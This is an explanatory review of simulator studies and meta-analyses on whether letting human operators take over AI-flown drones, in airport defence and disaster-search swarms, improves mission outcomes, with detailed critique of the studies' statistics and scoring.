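# Measuring what human takeover adds in simulated drone and air operations

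## Three forms of control and what counts as a gain

Many drones can fly a whole mission under software control while a person on the ground watches and can step in. It is hard to learn from real operations whether that ability improves results, because no two missions are alike and a past mission can't be rerun without the operator. In a simulator, researchers can run the same mission repeatedly, with the same starting positions and opponent, and change only who controls the aircraft.

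*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator in which five drones guard the restricted zone around an airport while a hostile drone tries to reach it. The defending drones can fly on their own, under remote piloting, or on their own with occasional human intervention. An experiment on takeover needs all three as its conditions, or "arms". In the autonomous arm, software controls the aircraft and no person can intervene. In the human-only arm, a person makes all the decisions under study. In the hybrid arm, software controls the aircraft and a person can take over some or all of that control. A takeover happens when a person takes control of an aircraft from the software, for a moment or for the rest of the mission.

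In a simulator, "human-only" control usually means setting waypoints (points on a map for the drone to fly to) rather than flying by hand. In the airport simulator, the operator looks down on a map, selects a drone with one mouse button and clicks with the other where it should go next, and software does the steering. The trained software agent has finer control, turning the drone one way or the other at every time step. So when the human-only and autonomous arms score differently, part of the difference may come from the controls rather than the quality of the decisions, because a person who sees the right interception course still has to select the drone and click.

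### Takeover and its neighbours

In some experiments, the person does even less. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), researchers at Florida Tech, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the company Aptima had each participant work with four simulated surveillance drones over a desert town. Even in the condition they called manual, the drones flew themselves, avoided collisions and photographed the soldiers they detected. The participant labelled each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end chose a safe route for a convoy.

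The other conditions in that experiment offered help that was close to takeover but did not amount to it. Under "advice", a message suggested a label and the participant chose one. Under "consent", the label was already filled in and the participant confirmed or changed it. Under "veto", the drones labelled and confirmed everything, and the participant could go back and correct a label. The researchers drew these steps from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, which starts from a computer that offers no assistance. They stopped at level seven, where the system acts and then informs the person. Control of the flying did not transfer in any of the conditions.

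Veto is the closest to takeover, since the software carries on unless the person objects. The 41 participants whose data the researchers kept identified more targets correctly under consent and veto than under manual or advice, and they reported a lower workload. But they left the drones' labelling mistakes uncorrected most often under veto, and the researchers suspect complacency. The evidence is thin, with only two mislabelled targets per mission, though it fits the design of the task, which showed participants every label under consent but didn't require them to look at any under veto.

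This difference in defaults is the main reason to distinguish takeover from approval. The mission stalls if an operator who must approve each action stops paying attention, but if the operator only has the option to take over, it continues as it would have without them. Apart from chance variation, a hybrid arm in which nobody intervenes therefore scores the same as the autonomous arm.

In goal-setting, the person tells the software what to achieve, such as which area to search first, and the software works out the flying. This can be hard to distinguish from takeover, since a waypoint is a kind of small goal. A workable test is whether the instruction replaces a choice the software was already making. Setting a new waypoint for a drone that was heading elsewhere is therefore takeover, while choosing the search area before launch is goal-setting.

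A person can start a takeover when they notice trouble, but they may miss it if they are not paying attention. The system can also start one by issuing a take-over request, a message that tells the person to take control. The request depends on the software detecting its own trouble, which it does worst when it is wrong with high confidence.

Studies also need a rule for when, if ever, control returns to the software. The person may release the aircraft with a button, the software may resume once the drone reaches its last waypoint, or the person may keep control to the end. Researchers should report which rule they used, because the hybrid arm's score includes everything that happens after the return. An operator can steer a drone out of one danger and leave it somewhere the software never encountered in training. If the mission then fails, the log will show that the software was in control,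 even though the takeover may have contributed to the failure.

### Three differences between three scores

Once a study has a score for each arm, it can report three differences:

- gain over the human = hybrid score − human-only score
- gain over autonomy = hybrid score − autonomous score
- gain over the better arm = hybrid score − the higher of the human-only and autonomous scores

Suppose the human-only arm wins 60 missions out of 100, the autonomous arm 85 and the hybrid arm 80. The hybrid's gain over the human is +20, but its gain over autonomy, which is also the better arm, is −5. If the hybrid arm had won 85, its gain over the human would be +25 and the other two gains would be zero. Publishing only the +20 would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell that giving the human access to the controls had lost five missions compared with autonomy alone.

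The gain over the better arm always equals the smaller of the gains over the human-only and autonomous arms. Complementarity means that the hybrid arm beats both, so both gains must be positive. A positive gain over autonomy is not enough. If the person alone wins 80 missions, the software alone 60 and the hybrid 75, the option to take over adds 15 wins for anyone who has already decided to let the software fly, but leaving the software out would add another 5.

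Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use other names for the same comparisons: "human augmentation" when the combination beats the human alone, "AI augmentation" when it beats the AI alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it beats both. They point out that human augmentation is a sensible measure where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. That covers much armed drone work. But human augmentation measures what the software adds to the person, while the value of the option to take over is the gain over autonomy.

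The gain over the better arm is slightly biased against the hybrid. If the human-only and autonomous arms would each win 70% of missions in the long run, one will usually score higher than the other over thirty missions by luck. The hybrid is then compared with that higher score, which is above 70% on average. The bias shrinks as the number of missions grows.

### The 2024 meta-analysis and what followed

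The broadest evidence on these gains comes from outside aviation, in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by Vaccaro and colleagues. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it on 28 October 2024, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Vaccaro and colleagues started from 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the combination. Those papers, from January 2020 to June 2023, reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

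The combinations did clearly better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pattern across this large body of real experiments is the same as in the invented mission scores.

In their supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues also report the equivalent of the gain over autonomy, comparing human-AI combinations with the AI alone. The average effect was g = 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, which includes zero. Adding the human helped a great deal (g = 2.20) in the 121 comparisons where the human alone was better than the AI alone, but made performance worse (g = −0.53) in the 249 where the AI was better. For drones, this split matters more than the average, because people mostly propose to hand the flying to software once the software flies well.

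One set of experiments in the sample, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, shows both outcomes with the same interface and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the machine.

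The arithmetic of corrections makes this more exact. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort every case by whether the human's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were right or wrong. With that sorting, the gain over the AI alone comes down to a subtraction:

gain over the AI = share of cases where the AI was wrong and the final decision right − share where the AI was right and the final decision wrong

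Cases in which both were right, or both wrong, cancel out. In the hotel-review task, people made four more right answers wrong per hundred than they corrected, while in the bird task they corrected seventeen more than they made wrong. For missions, the equivalent measure is the failures that the person recovers minus the successes that the person loses. As the AI improves, people have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to make wrong. Drawing on seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also describe a psychological effect they call the "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the algorithm can make people less willing to correct it, so that even its remaining errors get through.

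The 2024 result against the better of the two also depended on the kind of task. It was g = −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing text. The creation figure comes from only 34 comparisons and is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Intercepting an intruder is much closer to a decision than to writing text, so the decision figure is more relevant here.

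Still, −0.23 is not a forecast for drone takeover, because in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision. That person saw every case, whereas an operator with a takeover option must first notice that there is something to decide, often while an aircraft is closing on its target. Only three experiments had a division of labour fixed in advance. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model handled the images on which its own confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the rest to a person. This arrangement, which resembles a take-over request, reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The average effect across all three experiments was positive but far too uncertain to rely on.

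Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) replied in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reexamined the same 74 studies and found that the typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and without ever learning the right answers. Only 10 of the studies gave participants feedback on the right answers. In those, the human and AI together scored slightly above the better of the two alone (g = 0.12); without feedback, they scored below it (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative. Feedback seemed to help most when the AI also explained its output. No study deliberately varied feedback, so the pattern is only a correlation, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

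Their argument applies awkwardly to drone simulators. Someone classifying images can check both their own answer and the AI's against the correct one. An operator defending an airport can see whether the intruder got through, but after a takeover they see only how their own flying turned out and never learn whether the software would have succeeded. An operator who takes over too often could therefore keep doing so for a long time, winning most missions and crediting the takeovers for the wins.

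The original team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI (systems such as chatbots and image generators). It pools 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with data up to 26 October 2026. Human–AI combinations again beat humans alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall is smaller but remains without the outlying experiments (g = −0.20). AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The agreement with the 2024 results is more persuasive, because the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

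Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included the AI working alone, so more than 90% lacked the measurement needed to tell whether the person added anything.

### Mission score, time, workload and awareness

What a gain means depends on how the mission is scored. The score is usually a success rate, such as the percentage of trials the defenders win in Islam and colleagues' study. Surveillance studies tend to count correctly identified targets. The choice of score can change how the forms of control rank. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, target identification was best under consent and veto, but participants picked the wrong convoy route least often under advice and consent. Nobody picked the wrong route under advice.

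Time is the other common outcome. Shorter times are normally better, so analysts reverse the sign before computing a gain. Time alone can mislead, because a short time can also mean that the team lost early.

Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a mission. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Islam and colleagues had participants mark each on a 21-point slider. The performance scale records how well people think they did, not their mission score, and on the standard form a high mark means they think they did badly. NASA-TLX can show that a hybrid arm is less tiring than a human-only arm, but it cannot be used to measure the gain over autonomy because the autonomous arm has nobody to fill in the form. Many researchers also use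 a trust questionnaire or record how often people leave the software in control.

Situation awareness is how well a person perceives and understands what is happening and foresees what comes next. An operator who has lost it cannot take over usefully. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites work by Ruff and colleagues suggesting that a person whose only role is to override the automation gradually drops out of the decision process and finds it harder to decide at critical moments.

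To measure an operator's situation awareness, researchers can freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens, ask where each drone is and where the intruder is heading, and check the answers against the simulator's log. This gives an objective score but interrupts the task. They can instead ask questions while the mission runs and time the replies, which keeps the task going but adds to the operator's workload. Or they can ask operators to rate their own awareness afterwards. This is easy and doesn't disturb the task, but an operator who never noticed a second intruder has no reason to give a low rating.

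## Defending an airport against an intruding drone

In their airport simulator, Islam and colleagues compared defending drones flown by people, by software, and by software that people corrected during flight. They conclude that human-AI collaboration does better than either people or software alone, which would be complementarity. The researchers came from the University of Alberta, the defence company Thales, AI Redefined (which makes Cogment, the platform that runs the simulation) and two other Canadian organisations. They posted a preprint in December 2023, and the lead author's master's thesis on the same work followed in 2024. The thesis has sounder statistics than the preprint and, in places, different numbers.

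### The simulated airspace

The simulator uses a two-dimensional map, six kilometres on each side. The defenders have five drones, a ground radar and a control station. They win if one of their drones gets within ten metres of the intruder and disables it, and they lose if the intruder enters the circular restricted zone.

On advice from air-defence experts, Islam and colleagues made the sensors imperfect. The radar scans once a second, with a 5% chance of missing the intruder each time, and detects nothing outside its range. Positions from the radar and from the drones' own cameras contain errors. No drone can fly faster than ten metres per second. An earlier workshop paper on the project, *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023), adds that the intruder and the defenders fly at the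 same speed, so a defender that ends up behind the intruder can follow it all the way to the airport without getting closer. To win, the defenders have to work out where the intruder is going and get there first.

In the simple scenario, the defenders start at random points in a circle of 200 metres' radius near the zone, and the intruder starts in a similar circle 1,000 metres away and passes three fixed waypoints on the way. In the complex scenario, the intruder passes a single waypoint, which the simulator picks at random for each mission, so the defenders can't rely on one approach route. At full speed, the intruder needs about 100 seconds to reach the airport.

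Islam and colleagues describe the intruder as planning its attack with knowledge of the defenders' strategy, but in both test scenarios it follows waypoints that the simulator set before the mission began. An intruder that dodged would be a harder test for everyone, perhaps most of all for software trained only against intruders that did not dodge.

### How a person takes over a drone

Each drone has a list of possible controllers in order of priority. When a controller high on the list issues a command to turn or change speed, its command overrides those from controllers lower down. A takeover then goes as follows:

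1. The mission starts with no waypoints for the defenders, and software flies all five.
2. The operator sets a waypoint for one drone. This moves control of that drone from the software to the operator's controller, which flies it there by the shortest path.
3. The operator can add more waypoints for the same drone, or take over others in the same way. Any drone without a waypoint stays with the software.
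4. Once a drone has no waypoints left, the software gets it back. The operator can bring this about at any moment by deleting them.

The operator therefore takes and releases control through the waypoint, with no separate button for either. This is quick, but an operator who has misjudged the intruder's path and deletes a waypoint to think again also returns the drone to the software, perhaps without meaning to. Islam and colleagues don't describe any take-over request, so the operator has to notice trouble unaided. Commands take effect at once because communication in the simulator is perfect and instant, unlike a real radio link.

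The effects of a takeover are unusually easy to trace in this simulator because the drones do not coordinate with each other. Each drone's software receives the position of the restricted zone and, when a sensor has detected the intruder, the intruder's position relative to the drone. It receives these for the last three time steps, but gets no information about the other defenders. If an operator diverts one drone, the other four should fly as they would have anyway, unless the diversion changes what the sensors detect. Without such a change, a takeover can lose a mission only by diverting the drone that was going to intercept the intruder, and can recover one only by sending a drone somewhere the software would not have sent it.

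### Scores for people and for software

People who controlled the defenders through waypoints won 62% of missions in the simple scenario and 64% in the complex one. Islam and colleagues also wrote a basic rule-based agent as a benchmark. In the workshop version, it always sends the nearest defender towards the intruder. It won 60% of missions in the simple scenario and 53% in the complex one. The agent may have done worse when the intruder's route became unpredictable because flying straight at an equally fast target is a poor tactic once the target has got past.

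The main software agent learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Its reward was +1 when a defender disabled the intruder and −1 when the intruder got through, plus a small amount at each step for closing the distance. At every step, a neural network estimated how much reward would follow from turning each way, and the agent took the turn with the higher estimate. The rule an agent learns for choosing actions based on what it observes is called its policy. After 3,500 training missions, the agent won about 90% of test missions in the simple scenario and about 80% in the complex one.

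| Who controlled the defenders | Simple scenario | Complex scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People, setting waypoints | 62% | 64% |
| Rule-based agent | 60% | 53% |
| Learned policy | about 90% | about 80% |
| Learned policy with live human takeover | no figure in the preprint | no figure in the preprint |

The claim about collaboration needs a number in the last row, for the hybrid arm. The other rows give little reason to expect a high one, since the software beat people by 28 points in the simple scenario and by 16 in the complex one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was the stronger of the two.

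The human scores are also uncertain. The 62% score has a standard deviation of 17 points, and both figures also appear in the workshop version, when only seven people had supplied demonstrations. If the 17 points describe the spread between those seven people, their average is uncertain by about six points either way (17 divided by the square root of 7). The two-point rise from the simple to the complex scenario is much smaller than that, but Islam and colleagues suggest that people improved by playing more.

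It is also unclear how fully people controlled the drones in the human-only arm. A drone without waypoints seems to have gone back to software there too, because Islam and colleagues describe this rule without making an exception for that arm. They say people in the human-only arm controlled an agent "prior to training", so the software had probably not learned anything yet and would not have given participants expert help. Participants had to keep five drones supplied with waypoints or let some of them wander. That could have lowered their scores, and it would certainly have made the task more tiring than with drones that circled or held a heading until told otherwise.

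### Training a new agent on corrected missions

Policy correction, as Islam and colleagues call it, begins as ordinary takeover. A person watches a trained agent fly the five defenders and steps in with waypoints when the agent seems to be going wrong. The system records the whole mission, including the parts the agent flew, and converts the person's waypoints into the left and right turns the agent uses. Islam and colleagues collected 500 corrected missions from eleven people.

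They then trained a new agent from scratch in the simulator, like the earlier one, but took 30% of its training examples from the corrected missions and 70% from its own practice. The new agent flew alone in testing.

The method they adapted, by Hester and colleagues, can also push the network to prefer whatever the demonstrator did. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = max over actions a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

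Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the reward after action a in situation s, and a_E is the demonstrator's action. The margin l(a) is zero for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for the alternative. The penalty disappears only when Q is at least 0.8 higher for the demonstrator's turn than for the other one, which is a wide gap when winning the whole mission is worth 1. In the workshop version, Islam and colleagues dropped this term because it hadn't helped. The preprint includes it in the training formula again, so it is not entirely clear how much the final agents were imitating people and how much they were just learning from a better set of examples.

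In the complex scenario, the new agent passed an 80% success rate within 1,000 training missions. Islam and colleagues report that an agent without any demonstrations took 5,000 or more, although elsewhere in the preprint they say it reached 80% after 3,500. The new agent needed far fewer missions by either figure, but the 1,000 leaves out the missions used to train the earlier agent that people were correcting. The saving therefore applies to a team that already has a decent agent and wants to train a better one, since a team starting from nothing would have to train both.

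The most informative comparison for agents trained on human-corrected missions is with agents that learned from 500 missions flown by trained software alone. Both groups had the same number of examples from a capable policy, so they differed mainly in the human corrections. In the thesis, Islam and colleagues report average final success rates of 95% for training on corrected missions, 86% for software missions and 84% for missions that people flew alone. The corrections therefore added nine percentage points over the software's own examples, while full human demonstrations were no more effective than software ones.

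Islam and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety. The corrected missions passed through 4,116 more distinct map positions than the software's missions and 2,761 more than the people's. This may be because they kept only missions that the defenders won. The software's set therefore contains no starting positions from which the software fails, while the corrected set can include some where a person stepped in and saved the mission. If it does, the new agent learned from missions that the software would have lost without a takeover, and then handled such situations without a person.

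The new agent's advantage over one with no demonstrations is uncertain. The preprint and the thesis both give the improvement as 10% in their text, but the thesis's results table lists 95.33% for the correction-trained agent and 74.18% for the one without demonstrations, a gap of 21 points. The table also lists 74.18%, with an identical standard deviation, for the agent without demonstrations in the simple scenario, where the text reports about 90%. At least one of the two 74.18% entries looks like a copying mistake.

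### Five training runs per agent

Training by trial and error depends partly on luck, so Islam and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times, each with a different seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. They compared two kinds of agent with the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every value in one group with every value in the other. U is the number of pairs in which the first group's value is higher, with a tie counting as half. Five runs against five make 25 pairs, so U cannot be more than 25.

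In the preprint, however, Islam and colleagues report U = 2050.5 for one comparison in the simple scenario, and U = 74.5 for correction-trained agents against agents trained on human demonstrations in the complex one. They report an effect size of 0.662 with the second value. A common effect size for this test is 1 − 2U/(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of values in the two groups. This formula gives 0.662 if each group had 21 values, since 1 − 149/441 = 0.662. Each agent had only five runs, so the 21 values were probably successive points along the learning curves, which record the success rate after every hundred training missions.

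The points on a learning curve are correlated because they all measure the same agent. An agent that happens to find a good tactic early will score well at later checks too. Treating 21 checks as 21 independent results is like weighing one person every day for three weeks and reporting a sample of 21 people. It makes the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good) far too small. The right unit is the training run, since the researchers repeated those independently.

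In the thesis, Islam and colleagues repeated the tests with one value per run, and the main result held. Every correction-trained run finished above every run trained on human demonstrations (U = 0, p = 0.011), and the result against agents with no demonstrations was the same. This p-value is close to the lowest possible with five runs per group, since an exact test gives p = 0.008 for complete separation (2 divided by the 252 ways of splitting ten runs into two groups of five). The result against agents trained on the software's own missions was closer but still significant at the 0.05 level (U = 2, p = 0.036).

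In the preprint, agents trained on full human demonstrations were also significantly better than agents trained without demonstrations (p = 0.006). But when runs are the unit of analysis, the two groups' final success rates are not distinguishable (p = 0.67), though the agents trained on demonstrations still learned faster over the whole of training.

Even the repaired tests provide little evidence about people in general, because all five correction-trained runs appear to have drawn on the same 500 missions from the same eleven participants. The small p-value means that training on this collection reliably produces a good agent, but it doesn't show whether another eleven people would correct the software as usefully. Testing that would take several groups of people, with a separate agent trained on each group's corrections.

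### Whether the live team beat the software

The 95% agent is impressive, but it flew its test missions alone, so it belongs in the autonomous arm. It is evidence that people can help produce better software, which a drone operator could benefit from without having a takeover option in the field.

Eleven participants also worked live with a trained agent, each correcting it mission by mission. The success rate of these live teams is the missing hybrid score, but Islam and colleagues do not report it in the preprint, and the thesis's table of final success rates lists only trained agents. The preprint's evidence of how well the live teams performed is mainly the participants' own rating of their success on the NASA-TLX performance scale. Islam and colleagues submitted the work to the journal *Neural Computing and Applications*, so a later version may include the success rate.

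The claim also predates the corrections. Islam and colleagues already state in the abstract of the workshop version that human-AI teams outperform both people alone and software alone. The agents listed in that version learned from their own practice, from software demonstrations, or from a mixture of software and human demonstrations. None learned from corrections, and all flew by themselves, so "team" seems to mean software that has learned from people. Islam and colleagues kept nearly the same sentence in the thesis abstract, where a reader interested in human control of drones could easily take it to mean people and software flying together.

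The live team's success rate can't be reconstructed from the published numbers because the study kept only won missions. If the 500 corrected missions were all the wins from N attempts, the rate is 500/N, but the preprint doesn't report N. The study plan doesn't supply it either, since eleven people flying the planned 30 to 40 missions each would have produced at most 440, so some of them must have flown more. Discarding defeats makes sense for training, because an agent shouldn't learn from bad examples. But the discarded missions include every one in which a person interfered with software that was about to win, and lost. Those lost successes have to be subtracted before anyone can claim a gain over autonomy.

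By a rough estimate, participants in the complex scenario would have had to pick out failing missions at nearly twice the rate of chance for their takeovers to break even. The software alone wins about 80 missions in 100 in that scenario. Suppose that people who take over win 64% of the time, their rate with full control, whatever the software would have done. Of the missions they take over, they then rescue 64 of every 100 that the software would have lost, and lose 36 of every 100 that it would have won. These gains and losses balance when 36% of takeovers happen in missions the software would have lost. Only 20% of all missions are of that kind, so operators who intervened at random would lose more missions than they rescued.

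This is probably too pessimistic, since the software still flies the other four drones when a person takes over one, and a clumsy intervention needn't lose the mission. People may also be good at the cases the software finds hard. Islam and colleagues plotted some of the flight paths and found that people took longer routes than the trained agent and spread the drones more widely over the map. They suggest this could help from starting positions where the trained agent fails to catch the intruder. The nine-point benefit from training on corrections is also some evidence that people fixed something. The live team may well have beaten the 80% agent, but the preprint doesn't contain the evidence to show it.

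If correction training made the agent win more missions, human takeover would add less. A person can recover at most 20 missions in 100 when the agent alone wins 80%, and at most five when it wins 95%. Any future test of takeover in this simulator should use the correction-trained agent as the autonomous arm, because a sensible airport operator would install that agent.

### Workload under full control and under correction

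Thirty people agreed to take part in the user study, and eleven both flew the missions and completed the questionnaire. They came mostly from mailing lists for computing students at the University of Alberta and from partner organisations. About 90% were familiar with AI and games, and 80% had no experience with drone control or defence. Losing nearly two-thirds of the volunteers is a concern in a study of workload, because people who find a task exhausting are the most likely to give up.

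Participants watched instruction videos and then flew 30 to 40 missions controlling all the defenders. They filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire, flew another 30 to 40 missions in which they corrected a trained agent, and then filled in the questionnaire again. Islam and colleagues found significant differences on five of the six scales. Participants reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting the agent, and rated their own performance higher. Physical demand did not differ, as one would expect, since both tasks consist of clicking on a map.

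Correcting a competent agent should be easier than steering five drones at once, but it is hard to say how much easier, because participants always did the full-control round first. By the time they began the second round, they had spent half an hour or more learning the map, the mouse buttons and the intruder's habits, and most had never done anything similar. Islam and colleagues believe that people improved with play. Practice alone could therefore have made the second round feel easier, though fatigue could have made it feel harder.

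The standard remedy is to have half of the participants start with each condition. Suppose correction itself lowers mental demand by c points, and the second condition feels p points easier whichever one it is. People who correct second will report a drop of c + p, and people who correct first will report a drop of c − p, so the average of the two groups is c. If everyone corrects second, the study measures c + p and cannot separate the effect of correction from the effect of order.

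The wording of the questions creates another problem, which would remain even with a balanced order. Islam and colleagues changed the standard items to ask for a comparison, for example how mentally demanding the task was "compared to the previous round". The first round had no previous round, so participants presumably rated the task itself, whereas after the second they were rating a change. Someone who found both rounds equally hard might mark the first as 15 on the 21-point slider because it was fairly demanding, and the second as 11, the midpoint, because it was no different from before. The analysis would then show a four-point fall in workload even though the workload had stayed the same.

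Participants could also pause the simulation or run it at normal, double or five times normal speed. Pausing gave them time to think that an operator defending a real airport would not have, which probably inflates the measured performance of any arm with a human in it. Control over speed also affects the time-pressure ratings, since participants who felt rushed at five times normal speed had chosen that speed. A participant who trusted the trained agent could run the second round fast and watch, or run it slowly and relax. The preprint does not report which speeds participants used in each round, so the ratings may partly reflect those choices.

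The test for the workload scores also uses the wrong units. Islam and colleagues again used the Mann-Whitney test, which assumes two separate groups of people, but the same eleven people gave ratings in both rounds. Pairing each of the eleven ratings from one round with each from the other gives 121 pairs, and for mental demand they report U = 113, so the ratings from one round were higher in nearly all pairs. The natural analysis would test whether the eleven people's changes between rounds lean in one direction, as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test does.

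This mistake probably mattered less than the one with the learning curves. People who give high marks in one round tend to give high marks in the other, and a test that ignores this usually understates the evidence for a change. The exact p-values still can't be right, because with eleven people an exact signed-rank test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 2/2¹¹, or about 0.001, and the one reported for mental demand is 0.0006. Testing six scales also raises the chance of a false positive. A strict but common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives 0.008. On the reported figures, mental demand, effort and frustration fall below that threshold, but time pressure (p = 0.043) and self-rated performance (p = 0.0098) do not.

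The direction of the performance result is also unclear. Its U of 100 lies on the same side of the halfway mark as the values for mental demand and effort, both of which fell. If Islam and colleagues ran all six comparisons in the same direction, performance ratings also fell when people corrected the agent. On the standard form, where a low rating means success, that would mean people felt they had done better. On the study's own version, which asks how successful participants were on a slider from "very low" to "very high", it would mean they felt they had done worse. Islam and colleagues may instead have swapped the two rounds for that scale. The mission records would show how the participants actually did, and Islam and colleagues offer their datasets on request.

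## Searching a disaster area with a drone swarm

In a search for casualties, software can decide which drone flies where while a person looks at the pictures, whereas at the airport both steered drones towards an intruder. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) presents the Human And Robot Interactive Swarm simulator (HARIS) for studying this division of work. It runs in a web browser, so many people can take part without visiting a laboratory. The paper's example compares untrained people working with a swarm against the same swarm running alone.

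### What the swarm does and what the person can change

By default, a mission has five drones and twelve possible casualties on a real map. The drones divide the possible casualties among themselves using an algorithm called max-sum. They exchange messages to find an allocation with low total energy use. Each drone then flies to its target and finds out whether the casualty is real.

The person can reassign a drone to a different target, which is a takeover because it replaces a choice the software has already made. They can also watch the drone's camera image, which is blurred at first and sharpens as the drone gets closer, and press "Casualty" or "No Casualty" before the drone arrives. If they decide early, the drone doesn't have to fly the rest of the way, which would be a waste if the target were only a log.

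Max-sum can treat a person's preferences as constraints, so reassigning one drone may change where the others go. A single takeover in HARIS could therefore improve or worsen the whole allocation, which makes its effect harder to trace than in the airport simulator, where the other four drones mostly carried on as before.

For the autonomous arm, Hunt and colleagues ran the scenario without human assistance and gave users the result as a benchmark to beat. The drones in that arm had to fly all the way to each target, because only a person could judge a target before a drone reached it.

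### A score made of speed and accuracy

Hunt and colleagues score each mission with one number:

score = classifications per minute × share of classifications that are correct

Suppose a fast team classifies 12 targets in eight minutes and gets 7 right, while a careful team classifies 10 in the same time and gets 9 right. The fast team scores 1.5 × 0.583 = 0.875, and the careful team scores 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125. The number of classifications cancels out, so the score is the number of correct classifications per minute. The formula has no explicit weights, but because it multiplies speed by accuracy, a 10% rise in either one raises the score by the same amount.

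This formula penalizes a wrong answer only by the time it took. Suppose the swarm alone is always right because it checks every target up close, and a person's early calls halve the time per target. The team would then outscore the swarm if more than half of its calls were right. At 64% accuracy, it would score 28% higher than the swarm while getting more than one target in three wrong, which few rescue services would consider an improvement.

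Hunt and colleagues write that the comparison lets them "clearly demonstrate" the benefit of untrained users. But they don't report the number of participants, scores for people working with the swarm, or a score for the swarm alone. They say only that they *expect* the human-swarm team to score higher. The three-page paper accompanied a conference demonstration, and it illustrates how to run such a comparison but doesn't provide evidence about whether the team outscores the swarm alone.

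### Identifying casualties from poor pictures

The controlled studies on HARIS compare ways of helping the person. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, recruited 120 people online for a simulated search of a park in Southampton. Participants marked regions to search, and either accepted the software's allocation of drones or assigned them by hand. The drones sent back low-resolution pictures, and the participant decided whether each showed a human casualty.

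One group had only these pictures, while the other could also request a better one, which appeared after a spare drone had flown to the target and back. Everyone flew two eight-minute missions, one with 8 targets (5 casualties and 3 decoys) and one with 12 (7 casualties and 5 decoys). Half of each group was meant to start with each mission, which addresses the order problem that weakened the airport study's workload results.

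Participants who had only poor pictures classified 720 targets and got 73% right. Those who could request better pictures did so about half the time, and they classified 656 targets and got 87% right. They also misclassified fewer real casualties as something else, 49 compared with 83. On average, participants classified 11.5 of the 20 targets, which left many casualties unclassified.

When participants could request better pictures, they reported a higher workload (4.8 against 4.1, with standard deviations of about 1.9) and slightly more trust in the swarm. The tests for both results appear to treat each person's two questionnaires as if they came from different people, which overstates the evidence.

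It is harder to say how much individuals differed at finding casualties. For the 8-target mission with poor pictures, Abioye and colleagues report that participants found an average of 0.74 of the real casualties, with a standard deviation of 0.08. That is too small to be the spread between people. The mission had five casualties, so one person's figure could be 0.6 or 0.8 but not 0.74. The standard deviation would be smallest if everybody had one of those two values, and even then it would be about 0.09. The real spread was probably much larger, since some people are surely better at this than others.

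### How the weights can pick the winner

Abioye and colleagues also combined speed and accuracy, but with a weighted sum:

performance = 0.33 × accuracy + 0.67 × speed

In this formula, speed is the number of classifications per minute divided by the rate needed to classify every target in eight minutes, so it runs from 0 to 1. The paper gives no reason for counting speed twice as much as accuracy. In the invented example, with 12 targets to classify, the fast team again scores higher, 0.863 to 0.855.

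The same thing happens with the real data. The table uses the published totals for the 8-target mission and assumes 60 people in each group.

| Scoring rule | Poor pictures only | Better pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 × accuracy + 0.67 × speed | 0.636 | 0.623 |
| 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × speed | 0.659 | 0.673 |
| Correct classifications per person per minute | 0.429 | 0.431 |

The group with only poor pictures leads under the published weights but trails under equal weights, and the ranking reverses at an accuracy weight of about 0.41. Under the demonstration's formula, the groups are practically tied, with 206 correct classifications against 207. In the 12-target mission, the group with better pictures leads under all three rules.

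These differences are small, and Abioye and colleagues describe the two groups' performance as similar, but that description also depends on the weights. A rescue service that cared mainly about accuracy would not consider 73% and 87% similar.

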